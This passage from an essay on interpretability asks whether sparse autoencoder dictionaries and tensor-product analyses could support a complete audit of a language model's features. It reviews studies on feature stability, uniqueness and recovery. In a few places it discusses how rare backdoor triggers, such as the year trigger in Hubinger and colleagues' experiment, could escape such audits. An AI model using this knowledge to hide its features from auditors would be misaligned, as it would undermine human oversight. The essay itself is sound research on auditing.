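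Suppose, for example, that a later unit multiplies the four numbers by 0.6, 0.8, 0 and 0 and adds the results. Its output is 1, the first number in John's vector. If we replace Mary with anybody else, the output is still 1, because everything in the patient role cancels out. The split into agent and patient therefore explains what this unit responds to. The rival split does not, since both of its parts change with the patient while the output stays the same. On this account, whether one decomposition is better than another depends on how the rest of the network uses the vector.

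Fodor argued in 1997 that Smolensky's solution still didn't work. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* argues that Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 reasoning failed but that their conclusion survives the counterexamples that Smolensky and others offered. The disagreement seems to be partly about what counts as a cause. The components of a vector do not qualify if a cause has to be a physical item that one could point to, but they may if it is enough that the behaviour would have been different had the component been different.

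In *Why Fodor and Pylyshyn Were Wrong* (1990), Chalmers used an experiment to challenge Fodor and McLaughlin's claim that a process can be sensitive to structure only if the representation strings together explicit copies of its parts. He took 125 active sentences, such as "John loves Michael", made from five words for each of three slots, and paired each with its passive. One network learned to compress each sentence into a pattern over 13 units and to unpack it again. A second network, with 13 input, 13 hidden and 13 output units, then learned to turn the pattern for an active sentence directly into the pattern for its passive.

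Chalmers trained the second network on 75 pairs of sentences and tested it on the other 50. It produced the correct passive all 50 times, and a network trained to go from passive to active was also right every time. The second network never unpacked a sentence into words. It had no room to do so in the original format, since each word alone took up 13 units.

This was a fairly gentle test of systematicity. The first network had already learned to encode all 250 sentences, including those in the test. With 75 of the 125 active sentences in training, every word had also almost certainly appeared in each of its slots. But Chalmers needed only to show that a network can respond to structure without explicit copies of the parts, and one success is enough to refute the claim that this is impossible.

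This result defends connectionism but poses a problem for the auditor. If a network can transform a whole sentence in one step, an auditor who lists "John", "loves" and "Michael" has described what the code represents but perhaps not any item that the network handles separately. Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument assumed that each concept is tied to a fixed set of nodes. Chalmers (1993) replied in *Connectionism and compositionality* that distributed representations can escape the argument because there may be "no context-free configuration that always and only represents a given concept". A dictionary element is supposed to be such a configuration.

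### Interventions on trained networks

The causal question is easier to test now than it was in 1990. An experimenter can subtract the vector for one component from a network's activations, add the vector for another, and see whether the network behaves as if its input had been different.

*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) studies OthelloGPT, a small transformer trained on 20 million transcripts of the board game Othello. The model receives only lists of moves, but earlier work had shown that its activation vectors encode the board. One kind of probe reads the board using 192 directions, one for each combination of a square and a state (empty, current player's piece or opponent's piece). Lee and colleagues trained a second kind, which has vectors for the squares, vectors for the three states, and a rule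 for combining them by multiplication. Both probes identify the contents of a square 99% of the time, but the second has only 57.5% as many parameters.

They then used each probe to change what the model represented on a square, for example by turning one player's piece into the other's. In 1,000 test positions, the moves the model predicted as legal matched the altered board with almost no errors, even after changes to several squares at once. The experimenters tried a range of strengths for the change in every position, which may make the result look better than it is. Still, the components clearly affect what the model does.

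Interventions succeeded with both decompositions, however, so success does not prove that the components are the model's own parts. If it did, OthelloGPT would have 192 unrelated parts and also a shared set of squares and states. Lee and colleagues found some evidence for the shared set. About 60% of the nearest neighbours of a square's vector belonged to squares next to it on the board, considerably more than when they trained the probe on artificial vectors. But they decline to say that the model itself uses separate representations of squares and states.

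A direction can also affect a model's answers without having the function its label suggests. In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) gave three language models sentences about pairs of people, such as a doctor and a nurse, and asked who had treated someone. They fitted a direction for each person by calculating which change to the activation vector would most favour that person as the answer. In Gemma-3-12B, pushing the vector along this direction raised the log-odds of that answer by 0.94, multiplying the odds by about 2.6. Pushing it the opposite way lowered the log-odds by 0.99, while a push of the same size in a random direction changed them by 0.01.

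Those figures alone do not establish that the experimenters had found the model's representation of the agent. If the push acted on who did what, its effect should depend on whether the doctor was the agent or the patient in the sentence. Dawlah and colleagues scored this dependence and compared it with the effect of pushing along the direction for someone the sentence did not mention. In Gemma-3-27B-IT, the strongest push changed the score by −0.18, and the push for the absent person changed it by −0.22. The direction made "the doctor" a more likely answer, but there was no sign that it altered the model's record of who had treated whom. This is perhaps unsurprising, because the method had selected the direction for its effect on the answer.

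The edits behind this negative result may have been too weak to change the representation of roles. To check their method, the experimenters tried to exchange one person for another in the activations, and this barely affected any of the three models.

Dawlah and colleagues got a different result by removing components. They used the Jacobian lens, a tool for reading activation vectors, to find a set of directions associated with individual words, then deleted the ten most active. In Gemma-3-27B-IT, accuracy on who did what fell from 99% to 74%, while the model could still match the people to descriptions of their work. Deleting ten random directions did almost no damage specific to roles. The other two models showed no clear effect of this kind. A probe could hardly read roles from the word-associated directions, so Gemma seemed to depend on something in them that the probe had missed. An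 auditor therefore has to test both whether information can be read from a component and whether the model uses it.

Predicting how an edit will affect the model's intermediate steps gives stronger evidence. Tang and colleagues correctly predicted how one attention head would respond to their swap of two words' positions. This kind of experiment identifies which component of the model reads the edited part of the vector, but a change in the final answer alone does not show this.

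### Whether trained networks approximate tensor products

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, looked for Smolensky's structure in networks that nobody had designed to have it. Smolensky is one of the study's four authors. They first decide by hand what the fillers and roles in an input are. They then fit the formula

W(Σ f_i ⊗ r_i) + b

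to the network's activation vectors, where f_i and r_i are the vectors for the fillers and roles, W is a matrix that stretches and rotates the result, and b is a constant vector. Finally, they put the formula's vectors in place of the network's own and check whether the network still gives the right answer.

Their simplest case was a small recurrent network that reverses lists of letters. With roles that give each letter's position from both ends of the list, the substitution worked at least 99.98% of the time in each of ten trained copies. It worked poorly when all the letters had the same role or when the roles counted positions only from the left, so the formula does not fit with every choice of roles.

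They then tested GPT-OSS-20b, an openly available model from OpenAI, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, programming and grammar. They replaced the model's vectors for the whole variable part of the input at every layer. With the best choice of roles, accuracy fell by no more than 2.4 percentage points on any task.

The experimenters can also use the formula to edit a single part. Given −2 + 3 × −4, the model should answer −14. Subtracting the vectors for the 3 in its position and adding those for an 8 should change the answer to −34, and edits of this type succeeded 97.8% of the time. The experimenters also edited roles, moving an adjective from the object of a sentence to its subject with 98% success and a prepositional phrase with 89%. Across 31 types of edit, the average success rate was 90.3%.

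Editing the vector at a word was nearly enough to change the filler there, but to change a role, the experimenters also had to edit the vectors at many other words. When they did not, success dropped substantially. GPT-OSS seems to store a word's identity mostly at the word itself and to spread the sentence's structure across the whole text. An auditor who examined activation vectors one at a time could therefore find all the words but miss much of their arrangement.

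These edits would also work if the model stored "John as agent" and "John as patient" as two unrelated items, the same ambiguity as in OthelloGPT. McCoy and colleagues therefore refitted the formula without certain pairs, such as C in third place, and tested it on inputs that contained them. If the model stored each pair as a separate item, the formula would have no basis for predicting the missing ones. Someone who knew all but n of the pairs and guessed the rest would have a one in n! chance of being right, or one in six for three pairs. The formula did substantially better than chance on every GPT-OSS task except arithmetic, at least when several pairs were missing. This is better evidence of reusable parts than a successful edit, because it shows that the vectors for fillers and roles recombine in a regular way.

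The fit is still approximate. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, applied the same formula to simple sentences with a subject, a verb and an object. They report explained variance above 0.90 for models built to summarise text as a vector, but say only that it was above 0.60 for ordinary language models. McCoy and colleagues take such imperfections as support for limitivism, a view Smolensky proposed in 1988, which holds that networks approach symbol systems in some ideal limit but realise them only roughly in practice. If limitivism is correct, neither side of the classical versus connectionist debate was quite right about the parts, because symbols play a real role in the network without being exactly present.

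One result from McCoy and colleagues fits this view well. They trained a separate network to reconstruct a complex sentence from GPT-OSS's vector for the full stop at its end. The network succeeded 71% of the time with the model's own vectors and 96% of the time with vectors produced by the formula. They infer that the formula is a cleaner version of a structure that the model implements imperfectly. But the formula receives the sentence's words and positions as input, so it may also restore information that the model had lost. The formula's higher score is only partly good news for an auditor, because the model acts on its own vectors.

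McCoy and colleagues do not claim that networks compute tensor products. They compare their work to describing a feather without explaining how it grew. Several other schemes for binding vectors are special cases of their formula, so the formula would fit a network that used one of those schemes equally well.

Fodor and McLaughlin could accept all these experiments but argue that the many numbers each edit changes in the vector, rather than the 8 or the adjective, cause the new behaviour. This hardly matters for an audit, because an auditor wants to know what the model would do if a component were different, and the best of these studies can predict that with considerable accuracy. The components are real enough for that purpose on the tasks the experimenters chose.

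More importantly, the experimenters knew what to look for. McCoy and colleagues specified every filler and role in advance, and Lee and colleagues knew that an Othello board has squares and pieces. An auditor searching for an unknown fault would lack this kind of knowledge and would probably start from an SAE's dictionary. The dictionary contains directions but doesn't show how they bind, a gap that Wattenberg and Viégas had already pointed out in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024). Lee and colleagues suspect that some dictionary elements are themselves combinations of a role and a filler. If so, the auditor would have to break those elements down further to find the real parts.

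## Whether there is one correct list of features

If some dictionary elements are combinations of smaller parts, an auditor has to decide whether to list the parts, the combinations or both. The activation vectors alone may not settle this. Suppose a dictionary has the elements d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (1, 1)/√2. The vector (1, 1) can be written with two active features, as d₁ + d₂, or with one, as √2 d₃. Both descriptions have zero reconstruction error. An SAE's penalty would favour d₃, as it favoured "recipe" over "Arabic legal text", but that is not evidence about the network.

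### Six properties or nine combinations

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) discusses a larger case. A network represents objects that each have one of three colours and one of three shapes, and each input shows one object. One list of features has six items, the colours and the shapes, and each input activates two of them. Another has nine items, such as "blue square", and each input activates one. Thorpe's codes were different ways for a network to store such objects, but here we can suppose that the network stores them in only one way, by adding a vector for the colour to a vector for the shape. Both lists still describe its activation vectors perfectly.

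The size of an SAE affects which list it learns. If the six vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, the coefficients for each object add up to 2 with the six-item list and to 1.41 with the nine-item list. An SAE with nine elements would therefore tend to learn the combinations, while one with only six would have to learn something like the properties.

Four elements are enough, rather than six, if the constant vector that SAEs usually add to the sum is the vector for a red circle. The four elements are then "green instead of red", "blue instead of red", "square instead of circle" and "triangle instead of circle". This list reproduces all nine objects exactly, though few people would call it the natural one.

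The choice of list can change the result of an audit. Suppose a later unit adds 1 for red and 1 for circle, and triggers some harmful behaviour by firing when the total exceeds 1.5. An auditor who activates the six properties one at a time never sees the unit fire, but one who activates the nine combinations one at a time sees it fire for "red circle".

One way to choose would be to look at how the rest of the network uses the vector, as in the dispute over tensor products. A later unit that responds to anything red is a reason to list "red", and the harmful unit above is a reason to list "red circle". But a network could easily contain both kinds of unit. A standard SAE also trains only on the activation vectors, so it learns nothing about how later layers use them.

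### When a vector has only one sparse code

A condition from the mathematics of sparse coding rules out ambiguities like the one in the first example. A set of vectors is linearly dependent if one of them is a weighted sum of the others. The **spark** of a dictionary is the number of vectors in its smallest linearly dependent set. In the first example, no element is a multiple of another, but d₃ is a weighted sum of d₁ and d₂, so the spark is 3.

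If the spark is greater than 2k, no vector has two different codes with at most k active elements each. If a vector had two such codes, subtracting one sum from the other would give zero, because both rebuild the same vector. The difference would involve at most 2k elements, and their weights would not all be zero because the codes differ. Those elements would therefore be linearly dependent, which is impossible when the spark is greater than 2k.

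A spark of 3 therefore makes codes with one active element unique. Guaranteeing uniqueness for codes with up to two active elements would require a spark of at least 5. Without that, a vector can have more than one such code, as (1, 1) does.

In a space of n dimensions, any n + 1 vectors are linearly dependent, so the spark of a large dictionary (the size of its smallest dependent set) can't exceed n + 1. For a layer of 512 numbers, this still allows a guarantee of uniqueness with up to 256 active elements, which is more than SAEs normally use. The limit is much lower if the dictionary contains related elements. If it includes "red", "circle" and their sum, "red circle", its spark is at most 3, and uniqueness is no longer guaranteed once two elements may be active together. An auditor who lists both the parts and their combinations to be safe therefore loses the guarantee.

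The spark doesn't settle whether six or nine is the right number either. The six properties are independent, so they have no dependent set. Among the nine combinations, red circle plus blue square equals red square plus blue circle, which gives a spark of 4, more than twice the one element active at a time. Both lists therefore pass the test, which concerns the number of codes within a given dictionary and can't be used to choose between dictionaries.

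Checking the spark of a real dictionary is also infeasible. With 4,096 elements and 40 active at a time, an auditor would have to check about 10^170 sets of 80 elements. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) uses a related condition, that elements which occur together must be close to perpendicular, and tests it only on combinations that occur in the data. The paper proves that two SAEs that satisfy this condition will have nearly the same dictionary and codes, provided that both reconstruct the data well and that the features occur in varied enough combinations. Testing only the combinations that occur makes the check feasible, but the guarantee then covers only data like the data tested, because unfamiliar inputs may activate combinations that nobody has checked.

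Nelson and colleagues also prove that, for some dictionaries, any SAE has an equally accurate alternative that uses the same elements but activates different ones on some inputs. For example, two SAEs could share the three elements of the first example, but one could activate d₁ and d₂ for (1, 1) while the other activated d₃. Auditors using these SAEs would have the same list of features but different records of what the network was representing.

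### Theorems for and against recovery

An auditor starts without a dictionary of features and has to learn one from the network. In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) ask when a learned dictionary can recover the hidden variables that generated the data. They study networks that learn to classify inputs. The hidden variables behind each input determine the probability of each label through a linear map followed by softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. Zhou and Klindt write n′ for the number of independent combinations of the variables that affect the labels, and m for the number of dimensions in the network's representation.

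If m is at least n′, they prove that every network with the lowest possible loss represents the variables linearly. Its activation vector is Az plus a part that the classifier ignores, where z is the list of hidden variables and A is a matrix. If m is smaller than n′, the best network is in general nonlinear, and no linear method can recover the variables. Their simulations with n′ = 8 fit this prediction, since nonlinear networks did better than linear ones when m was below 8, and both did almost perfectly when m was 8 or more.

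An auditor needs more than linearity, because A may mix the variables together. Zhou and Klindt give two sets of conditions under which the individual variables can be recovered. In the first, the network has as many neurons as variables, no activation is negative, and training favours small activations. Each neuron then stands for one variable. The second allows more variables than dimensions, as in superposition, but at most k variables may be active at once, and the true compression from variables to dimensions must have a spark greater than 2k. The network's matrix A then has the same spark, and z is the equation's only solution with at most k active variables.

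The second result offers some support for using SAEs, but its assumptions are demanding. It applies to networks that have reached the lowest possible loss, and it describes the layer that feeds the final linear readout. A language model is also a classifier, because it chooses the next token from a fixed vocabulary, but an auditor would want to examine its earlier layers too. The equation has a unique solution when A is known, but the auditor has to learn A as well.

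Peng, Kleinberg and Garg make the best case for a single correct list in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026). They assume that every activation vector is an exact sum of at most K out of M "atomic" features. They prove that no other exact description can use fewer than K features per vector, and that any shorter list must use at least 2K features for some vector. Any other list with the same M and K can differ only in the order of its features.

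Their proof needs a richness assumption, which is that every set of K features must occur together, and in sufficiently varied strengths. In the coloured shapes example, if "red" and "circle" always have strength 1, all red circles share a single vector, so one element can represent them and the nine-item list works. If the strengths vary independently, some circles are faintly red and others are deep red but blurred. Red circles then fill a two-dimensional region, which one direction cannot cover, so the nine-item list fails. Varied strengths therefore favour the list of six properties. The example still does not fully satisfy the assumption, because no object is both red and blue.

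Peng and colleagues point out that their theorem does not prove that atomic features exist. They add that its conclusion is so strong that someone could take it as evidence against the assumption it rests on.

In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) prove, without assuming that the number of features is known, that the shortest list is essentially unique and that any rival list only splits its features into finer ones. Their theorem requires that features be sparse, have nearly perpendicular directions and seldom occur together. When one feature occurs, the share of cases in which any given second feature also occurs must be far below 1/√n, where n is the number of features. With 131,072 features, this limit is about 0.3%. "Jazz" presumably occurs with "music" nearly every time, so any ordinary hierarchy of concepts breaks the condition. In simulations, the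 share of features that their method recovered fell sharply near the limit.

Peng and colleagues prove a separate theorem for hierarchies, in which a parent feature is active whenever one of its children is. They show that a large enough SAE can recover when each feature is active, at least for the more common families of features. The theorem doesn't determine the features' directions, because an SAE can move some of the parent's direction into the child's and adjust the coefficients to compensate. The result could be enough for an auditor who wants to know when "jazz" is active, but it is less useful to one who plans to edit the jazz direction and observe the effect.

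When such conditions fail, a low reconstruction error is weak evidence that an SAE has found the true features. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, show that an SAE can reach zero loss without recovering any of them. The nine combinations would be an example if the six properties were the true features. Tang, Saini and colleagues propose fixing some elements in advance to directions the experimenter already knows. This improved recovery in their tests, but it doesn't help with an unknown fault.

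### Dictionaries of different sizes

Nobody knows a language model's true features, so experimenters compare dictionaries with one another instead. When they train a larger SAE on the same activation vectors, several narrower elements often replace a broad one. This is called feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues found an element for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. In a larger SAE, three elements replaced it: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded text.

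If a larger dictionary only split the features of a smaller one, it would be a more detailed version of it. Leask and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 Small, using eight SAEs with between 768 and 98,304 elements. In a procedure they call stitching, they added single elements from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measured whether the reconstruction improved.

Some of the elements added to the smaller SAE made its reconstruction worse because they duplicated information that its existing elements already carried. These helped only when they replaced their counterparts. Others improved the reconstruction as soon as they were added, so they carried information that the smaller SAE had missed. Of the 1,536 elements in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close match in the smallest. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and the smaller SAE did noticeably worse on text that activated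 this element.

Splitting also didn't fully describe how the two SAEs were related, because some elements of the larger one resembled several elements of the smaller one, as "blue square" resembles both "blue" and "square". Leask and colleagues therefore trained a further SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the elements of a dictionary instead of activation vectors. The meta-SAE had 2,304 elements of its own and had to rebuild each of the dictionary's 49,152 elements from a few of them. It broke down an element for Albert Einstein into elements for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that begin with a capital E.

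To check whether such decompositions make sense, they gave a language model descriptions of an element's parts and asked it to pick the original element out of five. It was right 73% of the time, against 20% for guessing, which is decent evidence that many elements have recognisable parts. However, the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the dictionary elements. The parts listed for Einstein would suit several other German physicists, and whatever distinguishes him from them may be in the remaining 45%. So although the element has parts, the experiment does not show that an auditor could replace it with them.

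Leask and colleagues doubt that making SAEs larger will ever produce a single list. Peng and colleagues are more hopeful. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 elements for two embedding models, which turn texts into vectors for purposes such as search. About 70% of the directions in a dictionary of 4,096 had a close match in all five larger dictionaries. That would be surprising if features simply became narrower as dictionaries grew.

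Peng and colleagues also found that a feature can disappear and then return as the dictionary grows. In the smallest dictionary, one element responded to words that begin with "a", and it caught 96% of the test words that begin with "ab". In a dictionary of 2,048, the best such element caught only 24% of them, because a separate element now covered "ab". The largest dictionary had both a general "a" element, which caught 95%, and a separate "ab" element. They explain this by the number of elements an SAE can use for a family of features. With only one, it learns a blend of the family. With slightly more, it learns one element for each combination of parent and child. It separates the parent from its children only when it has enough elements to represent each of them.

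The budget includes the number of elements that may be active at once. When Peng and colleagues raised this number in the smaller dictionaries, the "a" element no longer disappeared. Some of the splitting in earlier studies may therefore result from allowing too few active elements, and Leask and colleagues' dictionaries, with around 40 active elements on average, could be an example. But the two studies examined different kinds of model. Peng and colleagues have yet to repeat their tests on the internal activations of a model that generates text, which an auditor would examine.

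### Dictionaries that differ only in their random seed

SAEs of different sizes could still give different but compatible lists. A disagreement between two SAEs of the same size is harder to explain away. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 elements each on the same layer of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order. The two SAEs differed only in their random initial weights.

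The elements of an SAE are in arbitrary order, so Paulo and Belrose paired up the elements of the two dictionaries to maximize the total similarity. They counted a pair as shared if its two elements had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular) and if matching by the weights that detect an element gave the same pair as matching by the weights that rebuild the vector. Only 42% of the elements were shared, and only 30% for SAEs with 131,072 elements trained on Llama 3 8B. When they trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the elements in any one of them had no match in the other eight.

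Many unmatched elements were hard to interpret, but some were not. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description could predict fairly reliably when it was active. Its partner in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. An auditor who trained only an SAE from the other seed would have left this element off the list without knowing it was missing.

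Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each dictionary element reappeared across runs. About half reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about a tenth in at most 5%. Elements reappeared more consistently than in Paulo and Belrose's study, partly because the dictionaries were smaller and the matching rule was looser.

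On average, removing the unstable elements damaged the model's predictions less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. The unstable elements also tended to respond to surface patterns such as capital letters, punctuation and fragments of words. This does not show that an auditor can ignore them, because average damage is a poor guide to danger. A feature for a trigger like the year in Hubinger and colleagues' experiment would be rare and superficial, and deleting it would hardly change the model's average performance on ordinary text.

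The unstable elements changed from run to run, but they occupied much the same part of the activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect with artificial data in which 100 features shared 32 dimensions. Eighty of the features had directions spread over the whole space, and SAEs found them in nearly every run. The other 20 all lay in one plane. SAEs found the plane but divided it up differently in each run, and an element from one run had only about a 25% chance of reappearing in another. This happens because any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, which makes the spark at most three. Once two of the features can be active together, a vector in the plane has many equally good codes.

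This shows that shared planes and similar subspaces can produce unstable elements. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that every unstable element in a real model arises this way.

The SAEs may not have seen enough data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5 million, 25 million and 50 million activation vectors from three language models and compared them with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. The SAEs came close to the reference in reconstruction with much less data, but needed more to learn the same features. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, the share of elements with a strict match in the reference rose from 2% at 5 million vectors to 29% at 50 million. More data clearly helps, but good reconstruction does not show that the list of features is stable.

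More data would probably not be enough to make SAEs agree on one list of features. Ghosh and colleagues prove that SAEs trained on different amounts of data will eventually agree, but only by assuming that the best possible dictionary is unique, which is the point in question. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on up to 10 billion vectors, the share of unstable elements fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%.

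### What an audit could accept

One reply is that auditors should list subspaces instead of directions, because the SAEs reproduce the subspaces. This could work for small subspaces with a clear subject. In GPT-2, for example, a group of dictionary elements represents the days of the week as a cycle. An auditor could list "day of the week" as one item and check the whole subspace, however an SAE had divided it. If deleting the subspace left a dangerous behaviour unchanged, that result would not depend on the choice of directions.

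The unstable elements in Gerasimov and colleagues' experiment do not form small subspaces of this kind. By their measure of effective dimension, those elements took up about 60% of the layer's dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable ones. An item that large would be reproducible, but nobody could say what it meant, and deleting it would probably ruin the model. Listing subspaces therefore produces a unique list, but its items do not each have a separate meaning unless researchers can break the large subspace into smaller ones that are also stable.

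Another reply is that several lists may be correct at once, just as a road map and a street plan of the same city show different things without contradicting each other. Leask and colleagues similarly recommend trying dictionaries of several sizes and using whichever suits the task. This advice is sensible for someone who wants to detect or change one known feature, but it is less useful for an enumerative audit, which has no particular task to guide the choice.

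An auditor could still accept several lists if they could translate between them and every verdict stayed the same. We can translate between the six properties and the nine combinations. An auditor with the six-item list would have found the harmful unit by testing pairs of items as well as single ones. With a large dictionary, though, testing every pair would take far too long.

The comparison with maps also fits only some of the evidence. A small-scale map leaves out streets but doesn't normally leave out a whole district, and what happened to "make sure" in the smallest dictionary is closer to leaving out a district. Two SAEs with different seeds are like two maps of the same scale that mark different places. An auditor could combine their features into a longer list, but Paulo and Belrose's results suggest that this list would keep growing with every new seed, at least over the first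 nine.

The remaining reply is that the SAEs are at fault and better training will produce a unique list. A defender of enumerative audits could accept this reply most easily, because the argument for such audits needs a unique list. Some methods are already much more stable than others. In Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison, SAEs with the older penalty on the sum of the coefficients had almost no unstable elements. SAEs that keep a fixed number of the largest coefficients had about 10% unstable elements, although they reproduced more of the variance (0.89 against 0.83). Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled the elements of many runs, kept the ones that reappeared most often, and retrained briefly. The resulting dictionaries were more stable and reconstructed the activation vectors nearly as well as before.

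Nelson and colleagues changed the SAE to bring it closer to the conditions of their theorem. On artificial data, the best version gave almost identical codes in every run. On Pythia-160M, they measured what share of the elements active in either of two runs were active in both. The share was 40% for a standard SAE and rose to 63% when negative coefficients were allowed. The version that had done best on artificial data reached only 38%, even though it had the lowest reconstruction error. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training fails to find the best solution.

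Even perfect agreement between runs would not settle whether the correct list has six features or nine, because every run might learn the nine combinations. Agreement can also result from how the SAEs were set up. Paulo and Belrose learned that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection, had started from the same seed. Another team had used that collection to match features between neighbouring layers, and Paulo and Belrose think the team's success probably depended on the shared seed.

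The theory of Peng and colleagues gives the clearest idea of what better training could achieve, and the result is not ideal for an auditor. They prove that a well-trained SAE recovers the most common atomic features first and reaches rarer ones only as it grows. If a feature's frequency is proportional to 1/i^1.5, where i is its rank, the number of features the SAE is guaranteed to recover grows only with the cube root of the dictionary's size, so doubling that number would take a dictionary eight times as large. SAEs recovered many more features than this in simulations, so the guarantee is probably too pessimistic. But they would still recover common features first, and a feature for a rare trigger would be among the last on which independent dictionaries came to agree.

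## Whether a list of features can be shown to be complete

Comparing dictionaries can reveal that one of them lacks a feature, as it did with "make sure", but not that all of them lack it. The usual test for features missing from every dictionary is reconstruction. The later layers of a network work from the activation vectors they receive, so if the dictionary elements rebuilt those vectors exactly, they would contain everything the later layers could use, at least for the inputs tested. But SAEs for language models always leave some error, and a small error can hide many features.

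### What a good reconstruction can hide

Researchers usually report explained variance, which is 1 minus the squared error divided by the total variance of the activation vectors. This measure gives the most weight to the directions in which the vectors vary most. Delisle and Tan (2026) show in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that this weighting can make the score misleading. Language models produce a few extremely large values, called massive activations, which can put nearly all the variance along a single direction. An SAE that reconstructs this direction well gets a high score almost regardless of how well it reconstructs the others.

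In Qwen-2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan's SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. The total is so high because the dominant direction alone holds about 99.9% of the variance. Across the models Delisle and Tan tested, the unexplained share outside that direction ranged from 12% to 33%. Handling the dominant direction separately reduced this share by about a third in Qwen but by less than 5% in the other models.

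Even a corrected score would measure variance rather than importance to the model. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Gurnee and colleagues used the Jacobian lens to split concept vectors into two parts. The smaller part held 6 to 7% of the variance. When they swapped it for the corresponding part of another concept's vector, the other concept appeared among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials. Swapping the larger part had this effect in only 5%. The experiment did not involve an SAE's reconstruction, but it suggests that a dictionary could explain over 90% of the variance and still miss most of what determines an answer.

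### Tests with known features

The most direct way to test completeness is to build artificial data from a known list of features and count how many an SAE finds. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) chose 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the features and built each vector from about 20 of them. They gave each SAE the correct number of elements and average number of active elements. They counted a feature as found if its cosine similarity with some element was above 0.8.

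The study compared four designs that differ in how they limit the active elements. TopK keeps a fixed number of the largest coefficients for each vector, while BatchTopK fixes only the average number over a batch. JumpReLU sets coefficients below a learned threshold to zero, and Matryoshka trains nested dictionaries of increasing size. When all the features were equally common, TopK found 99.9% of them. The other three explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. BatchTopK, for example, found 3 out of 3,200.

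Korznikov and colleagues then made some features thousands of times rarer than others, which is closer to what researchers see in language models. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK found 43% of the features and the other three found between 7% and 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

A feature's share of the variance is roughly proportional to how often it is active, so explained variance barely reflects whether an SAE has found the rare features. With the frequencies in this experiment, the most common 8% of the features account for about 55% of the variance. An SAE could miss the entire rarer half and lose less than 0.01 of explained variance.

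The artificial features were independent of one another, unlike a real model's features. Korznikov and colleagues argue that realistic correlations would only make the task harder. They also ran the four designs on another team's artificial data, which included correlations, and TopK again recovered features best.

We can run a similar test on a network trained on board games, because we know what a complete description of the board contains. Shi and colleagues report that Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on a transformer that had learned from chess transcripts. When they reconstructed the positions of the pieces from the dictionary elements, the best dictionary scored 0.85 out of 1. Linear probes on the same activation vectors scored 0.98, so the dictionary had lost information that the activations contained. It had still learned a great deal, since dictionaries for a network with random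 weights scored 0.01.

### Dictionaries with random directions

Without a true list of features to compare against, researchers judge a language model's dictionary by indirect tests. Korznikov and colleagues checked whether an SAE could pass these tests without learning proper features. They trained SAEs with 73,728 elements on Gemma-2-2B, along with three restricted versions. The first had random dictionary directions that never changed. The second could adjust its directions, but each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The third had fixed random weights for detecting when an element is active.

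The best handicapped versions did nearly as well as fully trained SAEs:

| Test | Fully trained | Best random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability: can a language model use an element's description to predict when it is active? | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Probing: can a single element identify a concept, such as the sentiment of a review? | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing: can the experimenters move Paris to Japan without changing the language Parisians speak? | 0.72 | 0.73 |

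No single baseline achieved all three scores, which makes these results a little less damaging than they look. The probing score came from the version with fixed random directions, which scored only 0.55 on editing. The editing score came from the version with adjustable directions, which scored only 0.66 on probing. In a wider set of comparisons, trained SAEs were significantly better at probing in 21 of 30 and at editing in 20 of 30.

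The adjustable version could also learn more than its restriction suggests. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that its elements had practically no chance of reaching any given feature's direction. But an element can keep a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point and still have a similarity of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. A similarity of 0.6 is high in a space of 2,304 dimensions. The version with fixed directions could still learn when each element should be active.

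Learned directions do outperform random ones on other tests. In Gemma, learned directions explained 85% of the variance, while fixed random ones explained 57%. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, for vectors that summarise satellite data, learned directions left 2.7% of the variance unexplained and random ones left 22%. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment on GPT-2 in which random directions were much worse than learned ones for controlling how the model completed a sentence about two people.

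Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of the tests rather than a judgment of SAEs. An auditor could have a dictionary full of clear, usable elements that still misses most of the model's features. TopK's success on artificial data does not remove this concern, because its random baselines also came close to the trained version on Gemma.

### Features too rare to find

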